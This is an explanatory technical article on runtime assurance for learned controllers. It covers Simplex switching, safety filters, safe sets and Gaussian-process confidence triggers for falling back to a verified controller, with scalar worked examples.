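# Falling back to a safer controller when a learned controller may be unstable

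## What falling back means for a learned controller

A controller is the part of a machine that reads the sensors and sets the motors, valves or brakes, usually many times a second. Engineers have traditionally derived it from the equations of the machine, and for simple machines they can prove that it works. A learned controller is instead a neural network, or some other flexible function, that a training program adjusts using data until it performs well in trials or in simulation. It can perform very well most of the time even if nobody can prove that it keeps the drone, car or cooling plant under control in every situation. Engineers commonly pair such an unproven controller with a simpler, more cautious fallback controller and a monitor that decides which of the two acts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on these designs,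 lists applications in road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft and spacecraft.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding when to switch. A fallback controller has limited strength and can rescue the machine from only some states, so the monitor has to act while rescue is still possible. Predicting how long that will be requires a model of the machine, and the model may be wrong.

### States, sets and a small example

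The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how it will move. For a car on a straight road, the state can be its position and speed. A model predicts the next state from the current state and the controller's input, and model error is the difference between the predicted and actual next state. A controller makes a system stable if the state returns to its target after a disturbance and stays near it.

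Take a machine whose state is a single number x, its distance from the target, and which moves in steps:

next state = 1.2x + u

Here u is the input the controller applies. Without input, a deviation of 1 grows to 1.2, then 1.44, so the machine is unstable on its own. The allowed region, meaning all states that break no constraint at this moment, runs from −10 to 10. The fallback controller pushes towards zero with an input of up to 1. The learned controller applies an input of up to 0.5, with no guarantee of its direction.

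Suppose the fallback controller takes over at x = 4. The next state is 4.8 − 1 = 3.8, then 3.56, and the machine reaches zero on the ninth step. If the controller takes over at x = 6 instead, the next state is 7.2 − 1 = 6.2, then 6.44, and the machine passes 10 on the ninth step. This failure is already certain when the fallback controller takes over, even though the machine breaks no constraint for the first eight steps.

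The strongest push exactly cancels the growth when 0.2x = 1, so the boundary is at x = 5. The states from −5 to 5 form the safe set, meaning those from which the fallback controller can keep the system in the allowed region forever. For any growth factor a above 1 and input limit m, the same calculation puts the boundary at m/(a − 1) or at the edge of the allowed region, whichever is closer to zero.

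The safe set is also an invariant set, meaning that under a given controller the system never leaves it once inside. Under the fallback controller, every smaller interval around zero is invariant too. Invariance is weaker than stability. At exactly x = 5, the fallback controller's full force only holds the machine at 5, so it stays safe but never returns to the target. Below 5, the distance |x| shrinks at every step until it reaches zero. This makes |x| a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function whose steady decrease along the motion proves stability. Other methods use a safety value V(x), which measures each state's worst-case margin from breaking a constraint. The safe set is then every state where V(x) is zero or more.

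Hobbs and colleagues stress that safety in this sense is a property of the machine and its controller together. In the example, the edge of the safe set would fall from 5 to 2.5 if the learned controller had to make the recovery with its input of 0.5. Their own example is a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car is in the allowed region because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time. With a maximum braking rate of one unit, a car at distance d from the wall is safe only while the square of its speed is at most 2d.

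The recoverable states and the allowed states can be the same. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a paper on learned control of mobile radio networks, Al-Eryani (2026) points out that there are fewer recoverable states than allowed ones only when the fallback controller cannot hold the boundary of the allowed region, and that a limit on the input does not by itself prevent it from doing so. If the fallback controller here could push with 2 instead of 1, it could hold the machine at 10, and every allowed state would be recoverable. The designer has to calculate whether this is true. If the designer wrongly assumes it is, the monitor will wait until 10 to act, although the fallback controller can recover the machine only if it takes over by 5.

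### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, the standard form of this design, dates from the 1990s and was not originally about learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) starts with factories that would not install better software. In one anecdote, a line manager blocks an improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the code had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars. The usual redundancy doesn't solve this problem. When three computers vote, upgrading only one has no effect because the other two outvote it, while upgrading two means that a bug in the new software will outvote the computer still running the old version.

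Their solution was to let the old and new controllers give different commands, provided that both kept the plant within the same requirements, and to keep a trusted safety controller in reserve. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum (a pole hinged on a moving base), which a personal computer kept upright while audience members rewrote the control software and inserted whatever bugs they liked. According to the report, control could only get better. The report doesn't give the number of trials, so the demonstration illustrates the idea but hardly measures its reliability.

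Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, restates the principle of his 2001 article on Simplex, which is to use simplicity to control complexity. He explains it with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one, because it is easy to check that a list is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead.

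Control is harder to check than sorting because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. The monitor can still check where the command would take the machine. Under Sha's rule, it rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without proof that they are correct. Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777, where the sophisticated normal controller should keep the plane within the limits that a secondary controller, built on control laws from the older 747, can handle.

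The 2001 article also defined the boundary for switching to the fallback controller. Sha used a Lyapunov function of that controller to find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the allowed region, and put the switch at its surface. Foo's lecture slides on the article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, explain that switching at the edge of the allowed region would be too late, just as braking right before a wall does not prevent a collision. The slides also list neural networks among the hard-to-verify techniques that may go on the high-performance side, which extends the design from factory upgrades to learned controllers. Designers still use this approach. For example, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer as the last line of defence for vehicles and robots that rely on large pretrained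 models.

A real monitor checks at intervals, so it has to act before the state reaches the edge of the recoverable region. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a test that requires every state the system could reach before the next decision to be allowed, and every state it could be in at that decision to be recoverable. In the example, the learned controller's worst action from a positive x is an outward push of 0.5, which moves the state to 1.2x + 0.5. This equals 5, the edge of the region, when x is 3.75. The trigger condition, the test that moves control from the learned controller to the fallback controller, is therefore |x| above 3.75. A monitor that checks only every second step has to allow for two such pushes in a row, which lowers the threshold to about 2.7.

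A monitor that checks the proposed command can be less restrictive. Hobbs and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the next state under that command, allows the command if that state is in the safe set, and otherwise applies the fallback controller's input. At x = 4.4, a learned command of −0.5 leads to x = 4.78, so the algorithm allows it, though the 3.75 rule would have blocked it. But this approach relies on the model's prediction at every step and leaves less margin for error in that prediction.

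In either version, the safety argument covers the fallback controller, the monitor and the model, but not how the learned controller works. Engineers can therefore retrain the learned controller without redoing the proof, which is the design's main attraction. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller to begin with.

"Safe" refers to the outer set in some papers and to the inner set in others.

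| Set | In the example | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed region | −10 to 10 | constraint set (Hobbs and colleagues); admissible states (Foo); safe operating set (Al-Eryani) |
| Safe set | −5 to 5 | recovery region (Foo); recoverable region (Phan and colleagues); recoverable set (Al-Eryani) |
| States in which the monitor leaves the learned controller alone | −3.75 to 3.75 | trigger set (Al-Eryani) |

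### Switching over or trimming the command

Simplex makes a full switch, so only one controller's command goes to the motors. A safety filter leaves the learned controller in place and alters its command as little as possible. In the common form that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every moment to find, among the inputs that keep the system in the safe set, the one closest to the learned controller's command.

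Suppose the machine is at x = 3.9 and the learned controller proposes an input of +0.5, which would take the state to 5.18. A switch applies −1 instead, which brings the state to 3.68. A filter reduces the input to 0.32, the largest value that keeps the next state at or below 5. This preserves most of the proposed input but leaves the machine at exactly 5, where only the full input of −1 can keep the state from rising further.

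Hobbs and colleagues consider smoothness the main advantage of filters. Switching controllers can wear out actuators or jolt passengers, and near the boundary it can produce chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth. Designers reduce chattering with a dwell time, the minimum time a controller must stay in charge, or with a separate condition for returning control to the learned controller. A filter avoids chattering but needs more computation and the derivatives of the model.

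The filter's smoother response leaves less margin for model error. Suppose that the true growth factor is 1.25 and not 1.2. From 3.9, the switch now leads to 3.875, and the filter's trimmed command leads to about 5.2. The fallback controller can recover the machine from 3.875 but not from 5.2. The switch keeps the machine recoverable because it intervenes more strongly than the assumed model requires. A designer can make the filter similarly cautious by giving it a smaller set to keep the machine within, but must then know how much smaller the set should be.

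### Why doubt about the model is a reason to fall back

Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. The system is safe only if the safe set is correct. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system departs significantly from that model.

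A small error in the model can be enough to make the fallback fail. If the growth factor is 1.25 instead of 1.2, the fallback controller can hold the machine only where 0.25x is at most 1, so the safe set shrinks from 5 to 4. An error of about 4 per cent removes a fifth of the safe set because the set's size depends on the growth factor's excess over 1, which rises from 0.2 to 0.25. The monitor's trigger is still set at 3.75, when it should now be 2.8. From 3.75, one bad push takes the machine to 1.25 × 3.75 + 0.5, or about 5.19. The fallback controller then takes over and pushes as hard as it can, but the machine moves to 5.48 and leaves the allowed region eight steps after the handover, even though every component worked as designed.

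One remedy is to design for a disturbance bound, the range within which the model's error is assumed to lie at each state. If the designer assumes an error of at most 0.05|x|, the worst growth factor is 1.25, the safe set extends to 4 and the trigger is 2.8. If the true factor is only 1.2, the learned controller is unnecessarily kept from operating between 2.8 and 3.75. A bound that is too wide therefore reduces performance, but the guarantee no longer holds if the bound is too narrow. The bound may come from physics or from data, for instance from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Foo notes that where no precise model exists, as in some chemical plants, engineers may have to map the recoverable states by experiment.

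The other remedy is to measure the model's error while the machine runs. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) considers damage that changes the machine, such as when the wheels of a cart balancing a pole begin to drag. The old safe set may then be invalid, and a monitor that compares the state with that set cannot detect this. *RSimplex* therefore adds a second trigger to the existing one at the edge of the safe set. An uncertainty monitor runs the model alongside the machine and produces a smoothed estimate of the mismatch between them. When this estimate exceeds a preset threshold, the fallback controller takes over, wherever the state is.

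In the scalar example, suppose the machine is at 2 with no input. The model predicts that it will move to 2.4, but it moves to 2.5. This is far inside the 3.75 limit, so a trigger based only on the state does not fire. But the error of 0.1 is enough to show that the growth factor is 1.25, and a fallback controller that takes over at 2.5 will succeed because the shrunken safe set still extends to 4. Doubt about the model should therefore be a separate trigger, because the evidence can arrive while the machine is still recoverable, whereas recovery may no longer be possible at the old boundary.

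For their proof, Wang and colleagues assume known limits on the size of the mismatch even after damage, a minimum time between failures, and sensors and actuators that keep working. They also need the state to be inside the fallback controller's invariant set when the switch happens, and they compute that set with room for the mismatch. So the method handles an unknown change within a known range. A change outside that range would defeat this monitor, much as the smaller change defeated the simple monitor above.

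### Retreat, reversion and handover

"Falling back" names three different operations in this literature, and they protect against different things.

Handover changes the policy by having the fallback controller supply the input instead of the learned controller. This switch is the basic mechanism of Simplex, but it does not help a machine that is already at 6.

In a retreat, the controller in charge steers the state to an inner part of the unchanged safe set, say from 4.5 to somewhere within 2.5. From 4.5 only the fallback controller is strong enough to do this, because the learned controller's hardest inward push leads to 1.2 × 4.5 − 0.5 = 4.9, which is further out. A learned controller instructed to keep to a smaller range could retreat on its own only from below 2.5, say from 2 to somewhere within 1. Retreat increases the tolerance for error, since a machine at 5 is recoverable only if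 the growth factor is 1.2 or less, while one at 2.5 is recoverable up to 1.4.

Reversion changes the safe set. Suppose engineers first assumed a growth factor of up to 1.25 and a safe set of 4, then gathered data, settled on 1.2 and widened the set to 5. When new measurements stop fitting 1.2, the system restores the set of 4. Simplex had a similar procedure for software versions from the beginning. The 1995 procedure runs a new controller in the background until its output settles, then switches it on, and automatically returns to the old one if the switch fails. Reverting to an old controller is fairly harmless as long as it can handle the present state. The same condition applies to reverting to an old set, because the monitor's limits change at once but the machine's state does not. If the growth factor really is 1.25, a machine at 3.9 when the set shrinks to 4 needs thirteen steps under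 the fallback controller to get back within 2.5, and a machine at 4.1 never gets back.

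## Proofs about shrinking the safe set when the model stops fitting the data

A designer who knows that the growth factor has risen from 1.2 to 1.25 can redraw the boundary of the safe set at 4. The monitor on a running machine has only a few measurements that disagree with the model, all from states the machine happened to visit, and recomputing the safe set may take longer than the machine needs to reach the old boundary. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) proved that a simple rule can keep the machine safe while the safe set is being recomputed, even if the model is wrong in places. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) extended the method with rules that use probabilities and can return control sooner. Both papers start from a statistical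 estimate of the model error and a worst-case analysis of what that error could do.

### Estimating the model error

The 2014 paper splits the machine's motion into a part the engineers know and a part they don't:

rate of change of x = h(x) + g(x)u + d(x)

Here h and g come from the engineers' model, u is the input, and d(x) is the model error at state x. The error could be air drag on a fast aircraft or the grip of tyres on uneven ground. It is unknown, but the method assumes that it depends only on the state. The software can measure the error at each state the machine visits by subtracting the model's predicted rate of change from the observed one.

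These measurements cover only the states the machine has visited, while the safety analysis needs a disturbance bound at every state. Both papers fill the gap with a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown function as a random draw from a family of possible functions. The engineer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the errors at two states are correlated. Under the kernel in both papers, nearby states have similar errors and the correlation fades with distance. Given the measurements, the process supplies a mean m₀(x) for the error at each state and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the data and large far from them. The disturbance bound is an interval around the mean:

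D(x) = [m₀(x) − zσ(x), m₀(x) + zσ(x)]

Akametalu and colleagues set z at 2 in their flights, for a probability of about 0.95. Fisac and colleagues calculate z from p, the probability with which the designer wants the bound to hold at each state. For p = 0.95 and a single error component, z is 1.96. If the error has two independent components, such as a vertical and a sideways force, each interval must hold with probability 0.975 for both to hold with probability 0.95, so z rises to 2.24.

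### The worst-case game and the safety value

The next step is to find the states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine in the allowed region despite any error inside this bound. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest constraint, counted as negative outside the allowed region. Suppose an opponent picks the error at every moment, anywhere within D(x), to push the machine out of the allowed region, while the controller picks the input to keep it in. The safety value V(x) is the lowest l the machine reaches from x when both play as well as they can. The safe set consists of the states where V(x) is zero or more, and no larger set is safe against every error within the same bound.

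Engineers compute V with a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. They lay a grid over the states, set V equal to l at each grid point, and work backwards in time, lowering V wherever the opponent can force the machine somewhere worse. They stop when the values no longer change. The update at each point uses the expression

max over u, min over d in D(x), of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d)

where f is the machine's rate of change and ∇V is the gradient of V, so their product is the rate at which V changes as the machine moves. The input that attains the maximum is the fallback action. It raises V as fast as possible against the worst error, or at least keeps V from falling. The learned controller may do anything it likes while V(x) is positive, and the fallback action takes over when V(x) reaches zero.

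In the scalar example with a disturbance bound of 0.05|x|, the safe set runs from −4 to 4. If the machine starts inside this set, the fallback controller keeps it from moving further out. The machine is therefore closest to the constraint at the start, and V(x) = 10 − |x|. V also ranks the states inside the safe set, from 6 at the edge to 10 at the centre.

Because the model may be wrong, Fisac and colleagues apply the full fallback action, which gives the largest predicted rise in V, rather than only adjusting the learned command.

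### The 2014 rule: raising the boundary

Everything so far depends on D(x) containing the true error. Akametalu and colleagues check this during operation with a reliability margin, which measures how far the latest measured error lies inside the bound. For a single error component it is

r(x) = 1 − |measured error − m₀(x)| / (zσ(x))

The margin is 1 when the measurement matches the mean, 0 when it lies on the edge of the bound, and negative when it falls outside. The designer sets a threshold between 0 and 1. The monitor also stores V_L, the safety value at which the fallback controller takes over. V_L starts at 0. When the margin falls to the threshold or below, the monitor raises V_L to the current V(x), unless V_L is already higher. The learned controller acts only while V(x) is greater than V_L.

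Suppose the scalar machine is at 3, where the bound is ±0.15. A measured error of 0.14 gives a margin of about 0.07, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the monitor raises V_L to V(3) = 7. From then on, the fallback controller takes over at 3 instead of 4. The measured error is still inside the bound, so the rule reacts when the model is close to failing at that state but has not yet failed.

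The proof that this works starts with the set of states where V is at least α, for any α ≥ 0. If the bound holds, the fallback controller can keep V from decreasing at every state in this set, so the set is invariant. Computing V once therefore gives a family of nested invariant sets.

The proof then uses the fact that a machine in continuous motion can leave a set only by crossing its edge. The error bound therefore has to hold only on the edge, as long as the fallback controller acts there. Inside the set, the true error may exceed the bound by any amount. If the bound holds all along the edge of at least one set in the nest, at a level between 0 and V_L, the machine stays inside that set. The level doesn't need to be known, because the fallback controller already acts at every state with V at or below V_L, including the states on that edge.

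This is a much weaker requirement than that of the ordinary switching rule, which needs the bound to hold on the edge of the full safe set. Suppose the bound of 0.05|x| holds out to 3.5, but beyond that the true growth factor is 1.3. A fallback controller that takes over at 4 moves the machine to 4.2 and loses it. With the boundary at 3, every edge between 3 and 3.5 is sound, and one is enough. (The example moves in large steps and could jump over a thin edge. The proof assumes continuous motion, so a monitor that checks at intervals needs short steps or extra margin.)

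The theorem requires a sound edge, but the monitor cannot confirm that one exists. It measures the error at one state at a time, but the edge is a curve in two dimensions and a surface in three, and the machine has visited hardly any of it. Raising V_L makes a sound edge more likely because it adds candidate edges. If the model is wrong everywhere, though, no edge is sound and the theorem doesn't apply. The rule then keeps raising V_L until the machine sits at the state with the highest computed V, which Akametalu and colleagues describe as the system's best effort given the information it has.

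A higher threshold makes the monitor react to smaller deviations, leaving more candidate edges but causing more false alarms. In their quadrotor flights, Akametalu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 with z = 2, so the monitor reacted to errors at least 1.8 standard deviations from the mean. Even if the Gaussian process were exactly right, the error would be that large at about 7 per cent of states. A machine that visits many different states will trigger the rule fairly often even when its model is correct.

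Each alarm has a lasting effect because good measurements never lower V_L. It returns to zero only after the software fits a new Gaussian process and computes a new V from it. This makes some sense, since a good measurement at one state shows little about the rest of the edge and so is weak evidence for reopening the region beyond. But it also means that how soon the learned controller regains its freedom depends on how fast the computation runs. In a similar earlier method, the system waits in a contracted set during recomputation. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes that method as overly conservative, and recomputation during operation as infeasible for most realistic systems.

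Akametalu and colleagues also discourage the learned controller from reaching the boundary by adding a penalty proportional to −log(V(x) − V_L) to the cost that the learning algorithm minimises. The penalty grows without limit near the current boundary and is almost constant far inside it.

### The 2017 rules: global and local confidence

The reliability margin uses only the latest measurement. The Gaussian process can also use that measurement to update its estimates of the error at other states, because the kernel links the errors at different states. Fisac and colleagues therefore add each new measurement to the data and recalculate the probability that the old bound D, which was used to compute the current V, contains the true error.

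Their global confidence is the probability of the condition that the 2014 proof had to assume:

γ(x) = P(for some α between 0 and V(x), the error lies within D everywhere on the edge V = α | all data)

The learned controller acts only while γ(x) is above a threshold γ₀ and V(x) is positive. If γ(x) falls to γ₀, the fallback controller takes over, and with probability at least γ₀ a sound edge still surrounds the machine. The chance of staying safe should be higher, since an error outside the bound may not push the machine toward harm. But this argument covers only one intervention. If the learned controller takes over again and confidence later falls in another region, the machine faces a new risk. If each of ten independent interventions has a 0.9 probability of a sound edge, the probability that one existed every time is only about 0.35.

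The global confidence is also very hard to compute, because an edge contains infinitely many states and the errors at all of them have to lie within the bound at once. This is a much stricter requirement than having the bound hold at each state separately. If the errors at 25 states were independent and each lay within its interval with probability 0.95, all 25 would do so with probability 0.28. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, which raises this probability, but calculating it then requires evaluating a joint normal distribution. According to Fisac and colleagues, numerical methods could do this efficiently for only about 25 variables, which is enough for five sample points on each of five edges, for example.

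A lower bound that takes less computation evaluates each edge separately and keeps the highest probability. This allows about 25 points per edge. For a machine with two state variables, each edge is a curve, and 25 points may be enough. With three state variables, each edge is a surface, and 25 points make a five-by-five grid. Even this bound can be too slow to compute on a robot's onboard computer.

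The local confidence asks only about the current state. Write d₋ and d₊ for the ends of the old interval at x, m and s for the mean and standard deviation after the new measurements, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. For one error component,

λ(x) = P(d(x) lies within D(x) | all data) = Φ((d₊ − m)/s) − Φ((d₋ − m)/s)

and for several components the software multiplies the terms together. The learned controller acts while λ(x) is above a threshold λ₀ and V(x) is positive.

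Measured in old standard deviations from the old mean, a 95 per cent interval runs from −1.96 to 1.96. If new data shift the mean to 1 and leave the standard deviation unchanged, the confidence that the error lies in the old interval is Φ(0.96) − Φ(−2.96), or 0.83. If the new data also halve the standard deviation, the confidence is Φ(1.92) − Φ(−5.92), or 0.97. With a threshold of 0.9, the fallback controller takes over only in the first case. The mean moves equally far in both cases, but halving the standard deviation puts more of the error's distribution inside the old interval, which raises the confidence above its original 0.95.

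The effect reverses when the mean moves past the edge of the interval. For a shift of 2, the confidence is 0.48 with the old standard deviation and 0.47 with half of it. Fisac and colleagues kept the old standard deviation in their flights to save computation, a simplification they call conservative. They are right as long as the new mean lies inside the interval. Keeping the old value slightly overstates the confidence once the mean is outside, but any threshold above one half would have triggered by then.

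The designer has to choose p and the threshold together. A larger p widens the disturbance bound, which shrinks the safe set but makes confidence in the bound less likely to fall. The table shows this for the scalar example, assuming that the interval of ±0.05|x| corresponds to p = 0.95.

| p | Half-width of the interval | Edge of the safe set | Local confidence after the mean shifts by one standard deviation, spread unchanged |
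|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.28σ | 4.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 1.96σ | 4.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 2.58σ | 3.76 | 0.94 |

Immediately after a new computation, the local confidence equals p everywhere, so the threshold must be lower than p. With p = 0.95 and an unchanged spread, a threshold of 0.9 triggers when the mean has moved by about 0.65 standard deviations. A threshold of 0.5 triggers only when the mean has reached the edge of the interval, at 1.96 standard deviations. A high threshold therefore interrupts the learned controller over small shifts in the mean, and a low one may trigger only after the error has left the bound. A small p with a low threshold gives the learned controller a large region and a late warning, which is a poor combination for a machine that must not crash.

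What the local rule guarantees is modest. With probability at least λ(x), the fallback action keeps V from falling at the current state. The guarantee doesn't extend to the states the machine will reach next. Fisac and colleagues do show that a bound that holds with some room to spare will keep holding for a short time. If the true error lies a distance δ inside the bound, that time is at least

Δt = δ / ((L_d + L_D) × C)

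where L_d and L_D limit how fast the error and the bound can change from state to state, and C is the machine's top speed through its states. With δ = 0.3, L_d + L_D = 2 and C = 3, this is 0.05 seconds. The local rule thus depends on repeated checks, and Fisac and colleagues describe it as a useful heuristic that keeps the system out of unexplored regions. It becomes a lasting guarantee only if a sound edge happens to exist, as in 2014.

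### When control returns

The 2014 boundary stays raised until a new model arrives. Under both 2017 rules, the learned controller resumes as soon as confidence is back above the threshold, provided V(x) is positive. Fisac and colleagues list several ways this can happen. The fallback action can move the machine to a higher V, where more edges lie between it and the constraint, or to a region where the model fits better. New data can also raise the confidence directly.

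Local confidence depends on where the machine is, so it recovers when the machine leaves a low-confidence region, even if nothing about that region has improved. If the learned controller still steers toward the region, the machine can go straight back, lowering confidence again and repeating the cycle. The rule has no dwell time and no separate, stricter condition for switching back to the learned controller to prevent this. The 2014 rule avoids this cycle by keeping the region closed, although it can still chatter at the raised boundary. Other designs set more conditions for switching back than either rule does.

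Recovery is also less informative than it looks. A kernel has adjustable constants, called hyperparameters, that determine how large the errors usually are and how quickly they vary from state to state. Refitting them after every measurement is too slow, so Fisac and colleagues keep them fixed until the next full recomputation. Until then, the measured values change only the mean, while the standard deviation depends only on where the measurements were taken, so it shrinks even when the values are very surprising. In the worked example, a confidence of 0.97 is correct if the kernel describes the error well. If the real error varies much more sharply than the kernel allows, the standard deviation has shrunk without justification, and the monitor may return control too early.

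A related problem arises when the error changes over time, because the method treats it as a fixed function of the state. If the wind picks up, measurements from calm air still count in full. For slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that older measurements gradually lose influence.

### Going back to an earlier safe set

Both triggers make the machine retreat within its current safe set, whereas reversion restores an earlier set. Fisac and colleagues prove that a set invariant under one disturbance bound is also invariant under any other bound that fits inside the first everywhere on the set's edge. The true error can take the place of the other bound, so an earlier set remains invariant, and reverting to it is sound, as long as the true error on its edge lies within the bound used to compute it. This holds however badly the newer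 model has failed.

In the earlier example, engineers widened the safe set from 4 to 5 after settling on a growth factor of 1.2, which new measurements contradict. The old set still works if the true factor is 1.24, because the fallback controller moves a machine at 4 to 3.96. But if the true factor is 1.3, the machine moves to 4.2, so the old set fails too. The monitor therefore has to check the new measurements against the old bound as well before restoring a set. An older bound isn't always wider than a newer one, because a Gaussian process can shift its interval as well as narrow it. If the interval moves from between −0.2 and 0.2 to between 0.1 and 0.25, neither interval contains the other.

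The old set also can't protect a machine that has already left it. The safe set is the largest invariant set under its bound, so if the fallback controller could guarantee a return from some state outside it without breaking a constraint on the way, that state would already belong to the set. No state outside the old set therefore has a guaranteed way back under the old bound. Once the designer widens the set from 4 to 5, the machine's safety depends on the new model whenever the machine is between 4 and 5, and restoring the old set while the machine is there doesn't change that.

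The machine may still get back. If the true growth factor is 1.22, for example, the fallback controller brings it from 4.1 to about 4.002 and then to 3.88. But the proof for the old set doesn't cover this recovery, which succeeds because the error is milder than the worst case. It is therefore better to test a wider set while the machine is still inside the narrower one, as far as the data there allow.

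*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) routinely goes back to an earlier set. Its safety check requires every planned recovery to end in a terminal set. The algorithm estimates the safe set anew in each training round, but uses the estimate from several rounds earlier as the terminal set. The aim is to prevent model exploitation, where the learner benefits from errors in the latest model. Because each plan must end in the older set, the method checks for a way back before the machine acts. The check still relies on the learned models, so the limitation above applies here too.

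### Validity across all states, and the choice of kernel

A disturbance bound that holds with probability p at each state separately may well fail somewhere on an edge. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025), by Choi, Strong and colleagues, addresses this when computing the safe set, before monitoring begins. Its method uses neither a Gaussian process nor a model, only recorded triples of state, input and velocity. If the machine moved with velocity v at a recorded state, then under the same input at a state a distance r away, its velocity can differ from v by at most Lr, where L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the dynamics change from state to state. The method computes the worst case for each recording and keeps the best of these, which gives a safe set that is certain to lie inside the true one if L is correct. But L is hard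 to establish from data, and a single L for all states has to be large enough for those where the dynamics change fastest. According to the paper, the switching rule is also rudimentary and may chatter.

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, put a Gaussian process in place of the constant and make the bound hold at all states and inputs together. They consider the largest error anywhere, measured in standard deviations, and choose a multiplier β that this maximum stays below with probability 1 − Δ. One version of β comes from a general inequality and covers the continuous range of states:

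β = E[largest standardised error] + √(2 log(1/Δ))

The other version is smaller and covers only the grid used to solve the problem. The software draws many random functions from the Gaussian process, records the largest standardised error of each, and takes the appropriate percentile of those errors.

In a test with two state variables and a probability of 90 per cent, β was 4.73 in the grid version and 6.45 in the continuous version. A bound for a single state would have needed only 2.15, less than half as much, which suggests how far the pointwise bounds of 2014 and 2017 are from holding at all states at once. The safe sets from the grid and continuous versions contained 74.6 and 63.0 per cent of the true safe set, respectively. The Lipschitz method's set contained 51.3 per cent, even though Oh and colleagues gave that method a constant computed from the true dynamics.

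The unknown dynamics in that test came from the same Gaussian process that the method assumed. In a second test, on a random polynomial system, that assumption was false. With 50 measurements, a kernel for very smooth functions recovered 92.4 per cent of the true safe set, while a kernel for rougher functions recovered only 57.0 per cent. All the sets lay inside the true one, so in this test the less suitable kernel restricted the system more than necessary but did not make it unsafe. These were small tests with noise-free data, however. A poorly chosen kernel can also compromise safety, because the interval will be too narrow if the kernel assumes more smoothness than the machine has.

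*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) examines such a failure in a related family of algorithms, which use Gaussian processes to tune controllers without trying unsafe settings. Their guarantees require an upper limit on the norm of the unknown function, which loosely measures its size and roughness. In numerical experiments, an invalid limit led to significant safety violations. The paper concludes that algorithms relying on such a limit cannot at present ensure safety in practice. Fisac and colleagues instead assume that the error is a draw from their Gaussian process, but a user can't verify that from finite data either. The approach of Oh and colleagues has the same dependence, and it provides no trigger or return condition for when later measurements contradict the kernel.

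### Computing time and other assumptions

The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, and the computation needed to find V grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has ten thousand points for two variables and a trillion for six. In 2017, Fisac and colleagues wrote that a new safety analysis usually takes seconds or minutes, and that some cases require offline computation, which is why a fast trigger is needed.

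For small models the delay has nearly disappeared. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, use a workstation graphics processor to solve a standard problem with three state variables on a grid 112 times a second. They solve a four-variable problem 61 times a second on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable. With 51 points per variable, each solution takes 0.22 seconds, which is too slow for a control loop running 30 times a second. Weekly and Bayen state that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables and that other methods remain the right tools above four. They have not yet tested the solver as a safety filter on a machine whose disturbances shift during operation.

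If the solver can update V as fast as measurements arrive, the 2014 boundary could reset within a fraction of a second, which would largely remove its main disadvantage. But a fast solver given a wrong disturbance bound would quickly compute a wrong safe set, so the monitor would still need to check the bound against new data.

For larger problems, researchers train neural networks to approximate the solution. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) trains a network to predict how the set of recoverable states changes when obstacles move, then uses a statistical test to find the largest part of the prediction that can be certified. In simulation, this runs fast enough for a moving robot, but the guarantee is probabilistic. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) solves the same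 worst-case game inside a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, and uses data to calibrate the range of possible errors. This extends the method to systems whose equations nobody can write down, though the safety value then refers to the network's internal representation of the scene.

The 2014 and 2017 proofs also assume the controller has the machine's exact state. A robot usually has only an estimate from noisy sensors, so its true state could be outside the safe set while the estimate is inside. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) treats surprising sensor readings as another bounded opponent in the game and enlarges the unsafe region according to the current uncertainty. The states it certifies are safe with a chosen probability, and the learned controller has a smaller region to operate in when the sensors are poor.

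## Proofs about keeping a checked plan back to safety at every step

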